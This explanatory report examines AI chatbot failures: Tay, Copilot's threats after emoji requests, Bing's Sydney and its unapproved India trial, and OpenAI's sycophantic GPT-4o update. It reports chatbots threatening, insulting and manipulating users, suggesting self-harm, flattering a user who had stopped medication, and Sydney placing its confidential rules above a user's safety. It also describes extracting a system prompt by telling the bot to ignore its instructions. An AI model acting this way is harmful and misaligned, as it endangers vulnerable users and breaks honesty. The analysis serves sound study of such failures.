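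Writers dropped "seems" without adding evidence, which is close to what Latour and Woolgar's work would predict. Exceptions include the one-sentence description in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 6*, which gives no cause. The difference matters in practice because an engineer who believes the poisoning story will guard the training data, while one who believes Thomas will look for leftover commands.

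### Whose responsibility?

Even if trolls dictated every offensive post, Microsoft had built Tay to publish their words under its own name. In *Bot authoring is not tool building* (2016), the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson wrote that the company "should have known better" because other developers already worked to a higher standard, but she credited it for owning the mistake.

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) made the fullest case against the developer in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*. They define learning software as software that changes its own program as it interacts. They argue that because nobody can know in advance how such a program will behave, its developers should expect surprises and take steps before release to limit the damage, and that ignorance of its future behaviour is "no excuse". They ask for a controlled environment for the software's early learning, review boards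 like those that oversee research on human subjects, openness about what the developers don't know, and more testing than ordinary software gets.

Their title suggests hindsight bias, but they could quote warnings they had published in 2008 and 2011. In the 2008 paper, they also assigned some responsibility to those who train and deploy a system, so it doesn't excuse the trolls. They are less convincing when they argue that close monitoring for the first 24 hours would have kept all of Tay's offensive posts from the public. Tay averaged about 100 tweets a minute, so staff could have screened them all only by slowing it down drastically or holding back most of its replies.

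The larger difficulty is that their argument depends on Tay having learned its behaviour. If the main fault was a fixed command, the failure had little to do with the special dangers of learning software. Microsoft would still be responsible, but for the more mundane reason that it missed a fault ordinary testing could have caught.

Neff and Nagy studied how Twitter users assigned blame. They collected 1,000 tweets, each from a different user, posted between 23 March and 6 April 2016 under three hashtags about Tay. They chose tweets that commented on Tay's actions and personality, sorted them by wording and tone, and compared their separate readings to look for blind spots. They found two themes. Some users saw Tay as a victim, a naive creature that Twitter, millennials or humanity had corrupted. One asked why Microsoft should apologise when Tay "just held up a mirror". Others saw Tay as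 a threat and compared it to the Terminator films.

Both themes, blaming people and blaming technology, tend to leave Microsoft out. Neff and Nagy found neither satisfying and proposed the term *symbiotic agency* for behaviour that people and software produce together. They pointed out that similar code had worked well on Chinese social networks, although those networks also differ from Twitter in how public they are. They gave no count for either theme, and because they selected the tweets for their content, the sample can't show how common each view was. They also repeated the accepted account, writing that Tay's "learning algorithms replicated the worst racism and sexism of Twitter", although their study did not try to find out why Tay became abusive.

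Microsoft's leaders later emphasized their own responsibility more, but they didn't change the explanation of what went wrong with Tay. The company's president, Brad Smith, wrote in a 2019 book that "pranksters" had trained Tay to be racist and that the episode showed AI needs stronger safeguards, according to GeekWire. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, was more direct in IT Pro's *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO*: "As designers of AI, it's our responsibility."

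### Copilot and the emojis

In February 2024, a Reddit user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder asked Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, not to use emojis because they caused "extreme pain". Copilot used one, apologised, and then used emojis three more times. It then told the user, "I don't care if you live or die." According to *Chatbots keep going rogue* (Davalos and Bass, 2024), Microsoft said it had investigated and found that a small number of prompts "intentionally crafted to bypass our safety systems" had produced such responses. The company said people would not see such responses "when using the service as intended".

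Colin Fraser, a data scientist, disputed this. He had asked Copilot whether he should "end it all". Copilot first told him he had a lot to live for, then suggested he might not, and added a devil emoji. Fraser denied doing anything "particularly sneaky or tricky".

Gizmodo's *Microsoft’s Copilot AI Calls Itself the Joker and Suggests a User Self-Harm* reviewed the whole conversation, which gave each side some support. Fraser had sent one message with more than two dozen questions. He had also implied that Copilot had called itself the Joker, the Batman villain, when he had never asked it about the character. Microsoft could reasonably call that provocation. But Fraser had begun with a simple request that Copilot avoid emojis because they gave him panic attacks, a detail missing from Davalos and Bass's account, and Copilot used them in all six of its replies.

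A reporter tried to reproduce the behaviour for Digital Trends' *‘Take this as a threat’*. He had assumed the Reddit screenshots were fake, but variants of the request to avoid emojis produced similar threats. Over 20 or more attempts, he noticed that the answer turned hostile when Copilot used an emoji in its first paragraph. When it didn't, Copilot ended the conversation without threatening him. Asking it to avoid commas caused no trouble, and describing the user's reaction to emojis only as "great distress" produced apologies instead of threats.

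This test was informal, with no published counts, and the reporter admitted that he was trying to break Copilot. Still, if the same request led to a threat only sometimes, depending on what Copilot wrote in its first paragraph, the user's intention can't be the whole cause. One possible explanation, which nobody outside Microsoft could check, is that once the model has used an emoji after promising not to, its reply resembles one from a cruel person, and the model continues in that character.

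The two cases differ in what the users supplied. Tay users who used "repeat after me" wrote the offensive words themselves. In a typical attempt to get around a chatbot's safeguards, users disguise a request for something forbidden. Davalos and Bass give the example of asking for a story whose hero collects bomb ingredients. The Copilot users asked for an answer without emojis and got threats they had not written. Some of them may have hoped for threats, but a person who really found emojis distressing could have typed the same request.

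Microsoft may well have been right that few people would ever see such answers, though it published no figures. Provocation can also reveal an existing weakness. Davalos and Bass noticed that the answers resembled those of Bing's Sydney a year earlier, and when Elon Musk said in 2025 that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts, he was describing a fault in Grok as well as in its users. Microsoft's announced remedy for Copilot was to strengthen its safety filters and block "these types of prompts". That might stop people from reusing the Reddit prompt, but it would not explain why one misplaced emoji could turn an apology into a threat.

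## What went wrong with Bing's Sydney, and who knew first?

On 23 November 2022, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that an AI chatbot called "Sidney" had become rude after Gupta compared it with a robot named Sofia. Sydney, as the name is usually spelled, was Microsoft's code name for a chatbot it was testing in a few countries. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot answered that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman (2023) reprinted part of the exchange in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*. In *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, Willison (2023) quoted another reply, in which the chatbot called itself "perfect and superior" and said feedback would not change it.

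Matsakis (2023) reported in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* that a customer service representative replied that she wasn't sure she understood the post and asked whether it was about "a Bing issue". Another forum user wanted the bot removed or "fixed completely". Nothing visible came of either message. The engineers Vaughan studied had examined each damaged O-ring and found a reason to accept it, whereas the person who triaged the Sydney complaint apparently did not know that the product existed, and the complaint may never have reached anyone who could judge it.

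Microsoft announced a new version of its search engine Bing, with a built-in chatbot, on 7 February 2023. Within days, users were posting hostile replies from the chatbot. On 19 February, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran the company's advertising and web services, wrote on Twitter that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". The next day Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data-mapping firm Nomic, posted Gupta's thread on Mastodon. Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases.

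The AI critic Gary Marcus first thought the thread was a hoax, then decided it was real. Mollman could not authenticate the replies, and Microsoft did not comment on them. A Microsoft spokesperson did confirm the trial, saying that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature "based on earlier models" that the company had begun testing in India in late 2020. The best evidence that the thread was genuine is its date, November 2022. A hoaxer would have had to know the code name and imitate the chatbot's manner three months before most people encountered either. Microsoft ran the forum and could have checked the date. The forum has since disappeared, but Willison noted in July 2025 that an archived copy of the thread remained.

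Some retellings were already less exact than the thread. The headline of Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* added that "no one noticed", although Gupta had noticed and told Microsoft. Futurism placed the trial soon after ChatGPT's release, but ChatGPT came out a week after Gupta's post. Futurism also suggested that Microsoft may have known of the problems before launch. The thread proves only that the company had received a complaint, not that the people who decided on the launch had read it.

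OpenAI, which supplied the model, may have given Microsoft a more direct warning. In June 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft early that year about rushing its technology into Bing without more training. Digital Trends commented, with four months of hindsight, that the warnings had "held water". The Journal's sources were unnamed people familiar with a strained partnership. Such a warning is compatible with what Parakhin said, since he was talking about feedback from the test markets. If both are true, Microsoft launched after a warning from its partner and with a user's complaint unread.

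### What the public saw in February

thezvi, in *AI #1*, a roundup by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, traces the public episode to Marvin von Hagen, who had posted the chatbot's confidential rules on Twitter. Bing found his posts through a web search, called him a threat to its "integrity and confidentiality", and wrote that its rules were more important than not harming him. Another user asked where the second *Avatar* film was showing. Bing insisted that the year was still 2022 and told the user, "You have not been a good user."

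The most famous conversation was with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times. Over two hours, the chatbot gave its name as Sydney, declared its love for him and told him that he was not happily married. Mollman (2023) reported on 18 February that Roose was "deeply unsettled". In another long conversation, the chatbot compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler and claimed to have evidence tying the reporter to a murder in the 1990s.

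Microsoft then limited conversations to five messages and each user to fifty messages a day. It also stopped the chatbot from discussing itself. When someone asked about its feelings or Sydney, Bing ended the conversation with a polite stock reply.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may be right in a narrow sense, because no team of testers can match the variety of what the public types. But a trial in one country had been enough to produce the behaviour Gupta saw, though not to bring it to the attention of anyone who recognised it.

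### Long conversations

Microsoft attributed the behavior to long conversations, which it said confused the model. In a review of the first week, it wrote that sessions of 15 or more questions could make Bing repetitive or push it into a tone the company had not intended. Jordi Ribas, who led work on search and AI, repeated the point on 21 February.

One outburst could plausibly lead to another because the chatbot's fifth answer becomes part of the text it continues in the sixth. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, described the same problem in models that have only learned to imitate examples. A small error puts such a model in a situation unlike its examples, and it then makes a larger error because it hasn't been trained to recover. ChatGPT, by contrast, tended to "snap out of it".

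Roose's two-hour conversation fits this account well, but the *Avatar* quarrel does not, because it began with a simple question about cinema times and a wrong date. A year later, the Digital Trends reporter found that Copilot, the successor to Bing's chatbot, could also turn hostile within a single reply.

Digital Trends reported that Microsoft slowly relaxed its limit on conversation length while refining the model. If the hostility had returned with longer conversations, that would have supported Microsoft's explanation, and if it had stayed away with an unchanged model, that would have counted against it. But the length, the model and the rule against self-discussion were all changing, so the later good behaviour can't be credited to any one of them. Longer conversations probably made the behaviour worse, but nobody outside Microsoft has shown by how much.

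### Provocation

According to the same review, users could prompt or provoke the unwanted tone, and Roose's transcript gives this some support. thezvi, who went through the transcript step by step, reports that Roose asked what the chatbot's "shadow self" would be like, using Carl Jung's term for the hidden side of a personality. He then asked which acts might hypothetically satisfy it. The chatbot listed acts such as hacking and spreading misinformation, which is a fair answer. Later Roose asked for a secret it had never told anyone, and it said it loved him.

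Roose's questions explain the chatbot's dark wishes better than they explain what came next. When he said he was married, it kept insisting, without being asked, that he was unhappy and wanted Sydney. Gupta provoked it even less, by comparing it with another robot and threatening to complain. But one user on the list of hostile exchanges had lied to the bot about who he was and claimed to have superpowers, so it was more or less correct to call him a liar.

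Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the Associated Press that OpenAI had done a decent job of filtering ChatGPT's toxic answers, and that it was "utterly bizarre" that Microsoft had removed those guardrails. People had been trying to provoke ChatGPT for more than two months and had got plenty of forbidden text out of it, but very little unprompted hostility. Both chatbots faced determined users, so the users can't account for the difference. But Narayanan's wording implied that Microsoft had started with ChatGPT's safeguards and removed them, and it was not clear in February that Microsoft had ever had them.

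Provocation was therefore still part of the cause in the best-known conversations. Microsoft gave the same explanation for Copilot in 2024, and it had the same weakness.

### A character from the training text

Several people thought Sydney was a wounded, possessive character from the model's training text, which the model began to play when a conversation resembled the right kind of story. Gwern suspected that Microsoft had trained the model on old chatbot dialogues, which would explain the emojis and what he called "teen-girl-like manipulation". Microsoft had years of earlier chatbots to draw on, including XiaoIce, whose technology had gone into Tay.

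A related idea, discussed on the blog thezvi as "the Waluigi effect", is that teaching a model to play one character also makes the opposite character easy to bring out. (Waluigi is the villainous double of Luigi in Nintendo's games.) The blogger behind Stratechery had asked Sydney to imagine an AI that was its opposite in every way, and it produced an alter ego called Venom. This shows that the chatbot could write such a character on request, but not that training against bad behaviour had created it.

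Web search was another possible source of the behavior. Bing could fetch pages while answering, so a question about Sydney might bring up articles about Sydney's threats, which the model would then treat as a description of how it behaves. thezvi thought this explanation was "probably technically accurate". There is direct evidence that coverage got into the conversations, because Bing called one article about itself a hoax and complained to the Associated Press about past reports of its mistakes.

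News coverage could have amplified the behaviour in February, but it could not have started it. Gupta's thread shows that in November 2022 the chatbot was already telling people they were doomed, before there was any public story about a hostile Sydney for it to read.

Gwern also predicted that later models would learn from web pages full of Sydney's conversations, so the character would be available to all of them, whatever Microsoft did with Bing. He called Sydney "immortal" for this reason. By 2024, people were reporting Sydney-like outbursts from other models, and Roose published a column, listed in Gwern's bibliography of the episode, about his "tainted reputation with chatbots". Chatbots that speak badly of Roose have presumably been trained on text about him, but that doesn't show that they inherited Sydney's personality. Copilot's threats in 2024 are also weak evidence for the prediction,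 since Copilot descended directly from Bing's chatbot and could have kept the fault without being trained on accounts of it.

No one refuted the idea that Sydney was a character the model had absorbed from its training text, and in a loose form it is almost certainly true, because a model's phrases can only come from its training and its prompt. But ChatGPT had learned from similar text, so the idea doesn't explain why the character came out in Bing but not in ChatGPT.

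### Larger models and stubborn faults

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, compiled the list of hostile exchanges that much of the later discussion drew on. He was surprised at how badly the model had been adjusted after its initial training, and wrote that he did not know why. He then offered what he called the scary hypothesis, that Bing's model might be larger than ChatGPT, since Microsoft had described it as more powerful, and that such faults might be harder to remove from larger models.

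His evidence was an Anthropic study, to which he had contributed, on how models answer test questions about their goals. Larger models more often expressed a wish to preserve themselves or gain resources. thezvi pointed out that expressing such a wish is very different from pursuing it, or from having any wish at all. The study was also about what larger models tend to write, not how well training can correct them, which was the subject of the hypothesis.

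On 14 March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 and Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing had been running on it, which proved part of Hubinger's premise right. The rest looked weaker because OpenAI also put GPT-4 into ChatGPT that day, and that version did not become known for threatening its users. Developers could evidently get a well-behaved chatbot out of this model, or a close relative of it. Doing so may have taken more work than it would have with a smaller model, as Hubinger's hypothesis said, but the public record doesn't show whether it did. Hubinger had presented the hypothesis as one possibility among several, and it was largely still treated that way when people stopped discussing it as an explanation of Sydney.

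### A hurried GPT-4

Gwern proposed in a long comment that Sydney was a GPT-4 model that Microsoft had prepared in a hurry, with some sample dialogues and without RLHF, and was not a relative of ChatGPT. thezvi reprinted the comment in full and thought his explanation the most likely.

Gwern's argument rested partly on timing. ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022 was a surprise, and Microsoft wanted to launch before Google did. RLHF is difficult because developers have to train a second model to predict people's preferences and then use its scores to train the chatbot, which can go wrong in many ways. *Supervised fine-tuning* is far simpler, because developers just collect examples of good conversations and train the model to continue them. Gwern reasoned that an engineer with two months and a fixed deadline would choose the simpler method. He conceded in a footnote that Microsoft's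 chief executive had seen the model the previous summer, so the engineers might have had six months.

The rest of the argument came from the chatbot's behaviour. Sydney repeated itself as models do before RLHF, since human raters mark repetition down. It wrote a wider range of poetry than ChatGPT. It was also faster, which fitted rumours about GPT-4's design. And a model that has only learned to imitate conversations will imitate bad ones when a conversation turns bad, because nothing in its training has penalised this. Gwern ended by asking whether anyone knew of behaviour in Sydney that only reinforcement learning could explain, which was a useful test because an example could have disproved his theory.

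On 14 March, Microsoft confirmed that Bing was running on GPT-4, as Gwern had suggested. Gwern then added a note at the top of his comment saying that he had been right and that Microsoft had confirmed "a non-RLHFed GPT-4". Microsoft had confirmed only the model and had said nothing about a lack of RLHF.

The claims that Sydney was GPT-4 and that it had no RLHF need separate probabilities. As an invented example, suppose a reader in February thought there was a 70% chance that Sydney was GPT-4 and, if it was, a 60% chance that it had no RLHF. The probability of both was then 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The March announcement raises the first figure to 100% and the probability of both to 60%. Whatever the starting numbers, confirming one claim doesn't change the probability of the other unless the two are connected in some further way.

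Gwern did have other evidence. At the launch event, a Microsoft manager had described the model's training in some detail without mentioning RLHF. Such an omission is ordinary in a product presentation, though it would be strange in a technical paper. In an account of its safety work on Bing, Microsoft (2023) referred to "state-of-the-art methods" for finding and reducing harms, which could describe training with or without RLHF.

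The Wall Street Journal's report in June was more substantial, and Gwern took it as further proof that Microsoft had skipped RLHF. According to the report, OpenAI had warned that the model needed more training to reduce inaccurate or bizarre answers. OpenAI would have given the same warning about a model with no RLHF, too little RLHF, or RLHF aimed at the wrong things. The report makes a rushed launch more believable, but it doesn't show which of these happened.

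The timing also suggests that Bing's chatbot started from an earlier copy of GPT-4. OpenAI finished the model's initial training in August 2022 and spent about six months on further training and testing before releasing it. Microsoft was building the chatbot during those months. An earlier copy would explain how two products based on GPT-4 could behave so differently. But that copy could already have had some RLHF, and Microsoft could have added its own.

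So the claim that Sydney lacked RLHF remains a good guess. But an edit to the post *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership* states that Bing Chat "wasn't based on that version of GPT-4", referring to the version OpenAI had trained with RLHF. This is a bare assertion, or a type 4 statement in Latour and Woolgar's scheme. It is also narrower than Gwern's claim, because it leaves open what Microsoft did with the version it had. A reader who remembers both statements could easily believe that someone had established that Sydney had no RLHF at all.

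### The leaked prompt

The rules that von Hagen published looked like Sydney's system prompt. Users had got the chatbot to recite them by telling it to ignore its instructions and print what came before, a trick called *prompt injection*. If the text was genuine, it could explain Sydney's behavior, because a model told to keep its rules confidential might treat a curious user as an attacker.

Gwern doubted the leaked prompts. A chatbot asked for its instructions will produce something plausible whether or not it can see any. Some of the longer versions also described abilities that Sydney could not have had, such as editing its own model. He was also defending a theory of his own, that Microsoft may have trained the model on dialogues containing an old prompt, which the chatbot might be reciting from memory. This would explain why it kept giving a date in 2022.

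Another commenter objected that he had extracted the same text many times without a web search, and that it had changed overnight when Microsoft updated Bing, which a memorised text should not do. He had also recovered a sample conversation hidden in the prompt by having the chatbot print it in an encoded form. Gwern partly conceded, replying that the leaks were not entirely fake, but not entirely real or complete either. He added that a Microsoft manager had said they left out the sample conversations. This made the leaks useless for his purposes, since Sydney might have invented any mention of "GPT-4" in them.

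Microsoft had meanwhile told The Verge that the rules were part of an evolving list of controls. This confirms that the leaked rules were real, though not that every line in every version was accurate. The commenter also had the better method. Repeating the extraction in different ways and checking what stays the same can distinguish a real prompt from one the model made up, much as repeated trials distinguish a lasting fault from chance.

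Whether the rules caused Sydney's hostility is a separate question. They probably explain some of its odd phrases, such as its habit of calling its instructions "confidential and permanent", but are less likely to explain its declaration of love. Only Microsoft could have tested their effect by running the same conversations with and without them.

### Was Sydney a warning shot?

Many people in AI safety hoped that Sydney would serve as a *warning shot*, an event that reveals a danger without doing much harm, so that others take the danger seriously in time. But they disagreed about what they had seen, and Sydney could not serve as a warning shot until they agreed.

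John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought it was a mistake to call the exchanges misalignment, and said Sydney was making "a whole big dramatic show". He argued that a model can write "I'm thinking about ways to kill you" without computing anything about killing. Language models often state falsehoods about the world, and their statements about their own plans can be false too. In his view, a misaligned output would be one that caused harm or that the model had optimised to cause harm, such as a message designed to drive someone to suicide.

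Hubinger replied that he had used a simpler standard. Microsoft presumably did not want its chatbot to threaten customers, and the chatbot did, so it was misaligned with what its makers wanted. The two disagreed partly about what "misaligned" means. But there was also a factual question of whether the threats reflected anything in the model's processing that would matter in other settings. One commenter observed that the distinction might not help much once a model could act. If a model that can send requests to other computers has just written a threat, its next action will continue that text, whether or not it "meant" the threat.

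People even disagreed about which fault was the serious one. In one test, Bing made errors in 7 out of 15 answers about recent news, according to thezvi. If somebody believed a false answer, it could do more damage than an insult people laughed off, but the false answers attracted much less attention.

Gwern later objected to the idea of a warning shot itself, in an essay that his *‘Bing Sydney AI’ directory* dates to 2024. He argued that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing terrible happens in one, or people would call it a disaster. Anyone who was not already worried can therefore see it as a minor bug that the company patched within days. In his view, people who say they will take a risk seriously after a warning shot are saying only that they will be convinced by whatever convinces them.

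He supported this with cases from outside AI. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody, but it became a warning because much of the American public reacted by turning against nuclear power. More serious accidents are now obscure.

Some of Gwern's readers thought the circularity could be avoided. One suggested fixing the criteria in advance, so that a system must both behave against its makers' wishes and be capable of serious harm. Another compared a warning shot to a bullet that failed to kill only because the gunman missed. Definitions like these make part of the question factual. Sydney would not meet the first one, since its unwanted behaviour was plain but its capability for serious harm was not. Definitions can't make people agree about the evidence, though, and Wentworth and Hubinger disagreed over the same screenshots. Gwern's point seems right about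 how such events get their label, but too strong if it means that no event could ever earn it.

### What Microsoft tested in India

In February 2023, Microsoft's phrase "earlier models" suggested that Gupta had encountered an older, cruder system. That became doubtful as former OpenAI employees began talking about the India trial.

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review powerful models before their first release. Microsoft has written that the two companies set up the board's procedures in 2021 and used them for several models, including GPT-4. Microsoft didn't give a date for the GPT-4 review, so its statement would be true if the review took place before the public launch in February 2023, even if an earlier trial had gone ahead without one.

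In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, told the New York Times that some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing without proper testing. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) noted that this was the only specific complaint in the Times article, and warned that readers hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations" would be disappointed. This was a reasonable reading of the evidence available that day, because Kokotajlo had reported what colleagues believed, and Microsoft, which was in a position to know, had denied it.

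A later Wall Street Journal account, summarised by Windows Central, reported more definitely that Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. It said an independent member of OpenAI's own board had learned of this from an employee after a meeting that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had attended.

The New Yorker's investigation of Altman, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, followed in April 2026. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*, an employee took the board member Tasha McCauley aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had spent many hours briefing the board without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said it was "just kind of completely ignored".

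The quoted passage refers to "an early version of ChatGPT", but thezvi wrote of an early version of GPT-4. The difference may be only loose wording, but it concerns the point Microsoft had disputed. thezvi also blamed the India test for putting the idea of Sydney permanently into the training data of later models. Nearly everything the public wrote about Sydney came after the launch in February 2023, so the launch is a much likelier cause.

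Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) gives the fullest chronology. Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing in India in 2022 without clearance, though OpenAI had reportedly advised against it. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw first told the New York Times that GPT-4 was not involved. The company confirmed the GPT-4 test after the New Yorker published its investigation.

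The date of Microsoft's confirmation is uncertain. Madhyamam was summarising other people's reporting and may have confused the date a magazine mentioned the confirmation with the date Microsoft gave it. Microsoft may have corrected its denial soon after June 2024, or only in April 2026. The evidence that it first denied the allegation and then confirmed it is stronger than the evidence for either date. Microsoft also may not have confirmed the whole allegation. It could have confirmed that GPT-4 was in the trial without confirming that the safety board had never approved it.

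Testimony at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman supported the second part. Rosie Campbell, a former member of the OpenAI team that prepared for advanced AI, testified that Microsoft released GPT-4 in India before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). She saw how OpenAI worked, but not necessarily what happened inside Microsoft. Still, her testimony, the Journal's account and Hilton's remark together make the missing approval fairly credible.

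None of this shows which model told Gupta "you are irrelevant and doomed". GPT-4 existed by then, Microsoft tested it in India that year, and the replies have the repetitive rhythm that people noticed in Bing three months later. But the Indian trial had started in 2020 on older models, and Parakhin described the changes since then as gradual. If Gupta was talking to GPT-4, his complaint was an early report of the same fault that made the front page in February. If he was talking to an older model, then a system without GPT-4's size or training had behaved in much the same way, and explanations that rely on GPT-4 would be weaker. Microsoft might be able to identify the model from its logs for 23 November 2022.

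## Why was the sycophantic GPT-4o update released, and did the rollback end the problem?

Microsoft has said little about how it decided to launch Bing's chatbot, but OpenAI was more open about a ChatGPT update that it released in April 2025 and withdrew within a week. The update made GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, flatter people absurdly. In an exchange quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), ChatGPT called a Reddit user's plan to sell "shit on a stick" genius. When another user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully," according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025).

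Some of these people were testing the chatbot. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* includes the example of a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger. Many others were praised without asking for it. Someone who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea was told it "has potential". Unlike Microsoft with Tay and Copilot, OpenAI did not blame its users.

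### Good results and a vague doubt

OpenAI builds an update from many small adjustments, which its teams test separately and then combine into one model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the reviews that follow. Offline evaluations use fixed sets of questions to measure the model's maths, coding, chat and personality. Safety evaluations mainly cover harm by malicious users and sensitive subjects such as suicide. Expert testers also talk with the model at length to judge how it feels to use, which the company calls a "vibe check". If these reviews go well, OpenAI runs an A/B test with a small number of users.

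Engineers made many candidate versions of the April update. The one that did best in A/B tests became known inside the company as HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Return rate had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, their New York Times investigation, was based on interviews with more than 40 current and former staff.

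The offline evaluations of HH also generally looked good, but some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company had to choose between favourable measurements and a few people's impressions, and it launched the update. A week later it called that decision "the wrong call".

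The favourable measurements were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. A chatbot that flatters people can do well on all of these, so the update was about as likely to get good results with this fault as without it. The offline evaluations weren't broad or deep enough to reveal flattery. The testers had less data, but only they were in a position to notice the problem.

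Even a sycophancy test might not have stopped the release, because OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track overall progress than to block launches.

Georgetown Law also lists wider conditions, including departures from OpenAI's safety teams during the previous year. It cites a Financial Times report, published two weeks before the update, that the company had cut the time and resources for safety testing. Cook and Woods would expect such background conditions, but the brief shows only that the cuts came before the update. More safety staff might have built a sycophancy test sooner, or they might have agreed with the testers that HH felt off and been overruled too.

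| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update. |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announces that it has "improved both intelligence and personality". |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Users complain while staff monitor early use. By Sunday, OpenAI decides to withdraw HH, and late that night it changes the system prompt. |
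| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours. |
| By Wednesday 30 April | OpenAI publishes a short explanation. |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes a longer one. |

The public noticed the sycophancy within a weekend, after weeks of preparation had missed it. It was common enough that even a small test could have caught it. Anyone who asked HH for an opinion had a fair chance of seeing it, including the users in the A/B test, who apparently liked it.

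### How an extra reward could favour flattery

OpenAI's explanation concerns the reward signals it combines in reinforcement learning to make some answers more likely than others. OpenAI says it considers whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behavior, which discourage sycophancy.

The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also included changes meant to make better use of fresher data and memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company did not say what the primary signal measured or how much weight each signal had.

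An invented example shows how this could happen. A user asks whether to spend her savings on a shop that sells only left shoes. The honest answer warns her that few people would buy only a left shoe and suggests trying a market stall first. The flattering answer calls her a visionary. The primary signal scores the honest answer 8 and the flattering one 5, while the thumbs signal, which estimates how much users would like each answer, scores them 4 and 9. The total score is the primary score plus the thumbs score times a weight.

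| Weight of the thumbs signal | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 5.0 | Honest, by 3 |
| 0.4 | 9.6 | 8.6 | Honest, by 1 |
| 0.8 | 11.2 | 12.2 | Flattering, by 1 |

The two answers tie when 8 + 4w = 5 + 9w, at a weight of 0.6. Above that weight, training makes flattery more likely. At a weight of 0.8, the primary signal still scores the honest answer 3 points higher, but the weighted thumbs signal scores the flattering one 4 points higher, so a signal can lose its influence even though nobody has changed it.

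Changes that look harmless separately can cause trouble together. In the same example, suppose OpenAI had set the weight at 0.4, and another change in the update had added 2 points to the flattering answer's score. The honest answer would still win with only the thumbs signal (9.6 to 8.6) or only the other change (8 to 7), so a team that tested each change by itself would have approved both. With both changes, the flattering answer would win by 10.6 to 9.6.

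The signals conflict when the truth is unwelcome, as it often is in questions about people's plans, beliefs and feelings. A maths problem would not reveal the fault, because users tend to like correct solutions and both signals would favour the same answer.

The mechanism is plausible, and part of it has independent support. Georgetown Law cites a 2023 Anthropic study in which models trained to predict human preferences often favoured a well-written sycophantic answer over a more accurate one. The study shows that approval can reward flattery, but not that this happened to HH. Retraining the model without the thumbs signal and comparing the two versions would test that directly. OpenAI has not published such a comparison, although it did later trace the source of another quirk, its models' goblin metaphors.

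### From a line in the prompt to a reward signal

Altman initially blamed more than one update, writing on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", in a post quoted by Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He did not name the reward signal or any other cause. In a later post he wrote, "We missed the mark with last week's GPT-4o update," according to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*. Both of OpenAI's official explanations also concern only that update.

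Outsiders first suspected the system prompt. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt before and after the change. The old version had instructed the model to "match the user's vibe", and the new one to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, gave this suspicion some support when he wrote, in a post quoted by Georgetown Law, that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". Willison noted that OpenAI had not confirmed that removing the "vibe" line was part of the fix, but wrote that "in the absence of a denial I've decided to believe that's what happened".

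OpenAI's longer post mentions the system prompt only as a remedy, saying that changing it on Sunday night had reduced "much of the negative impact". A new instruction can suppress behavior that came from training, so this doesn't show that the old instructions caused the flattery. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, warned in Goldman's article that telling a model not to be sycophantic might only teach it not to be sycophantic "when it'll be obvious".

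The evidence that the old prompt contributed comes from McLaughlin, an insider. OpenAI never publicly withdrew his statement or explained how it fitted with the later account. If OpenAI tested the model and the prompt separately, it has not published the results. The prompt received less attention once a more technical explanation was available.

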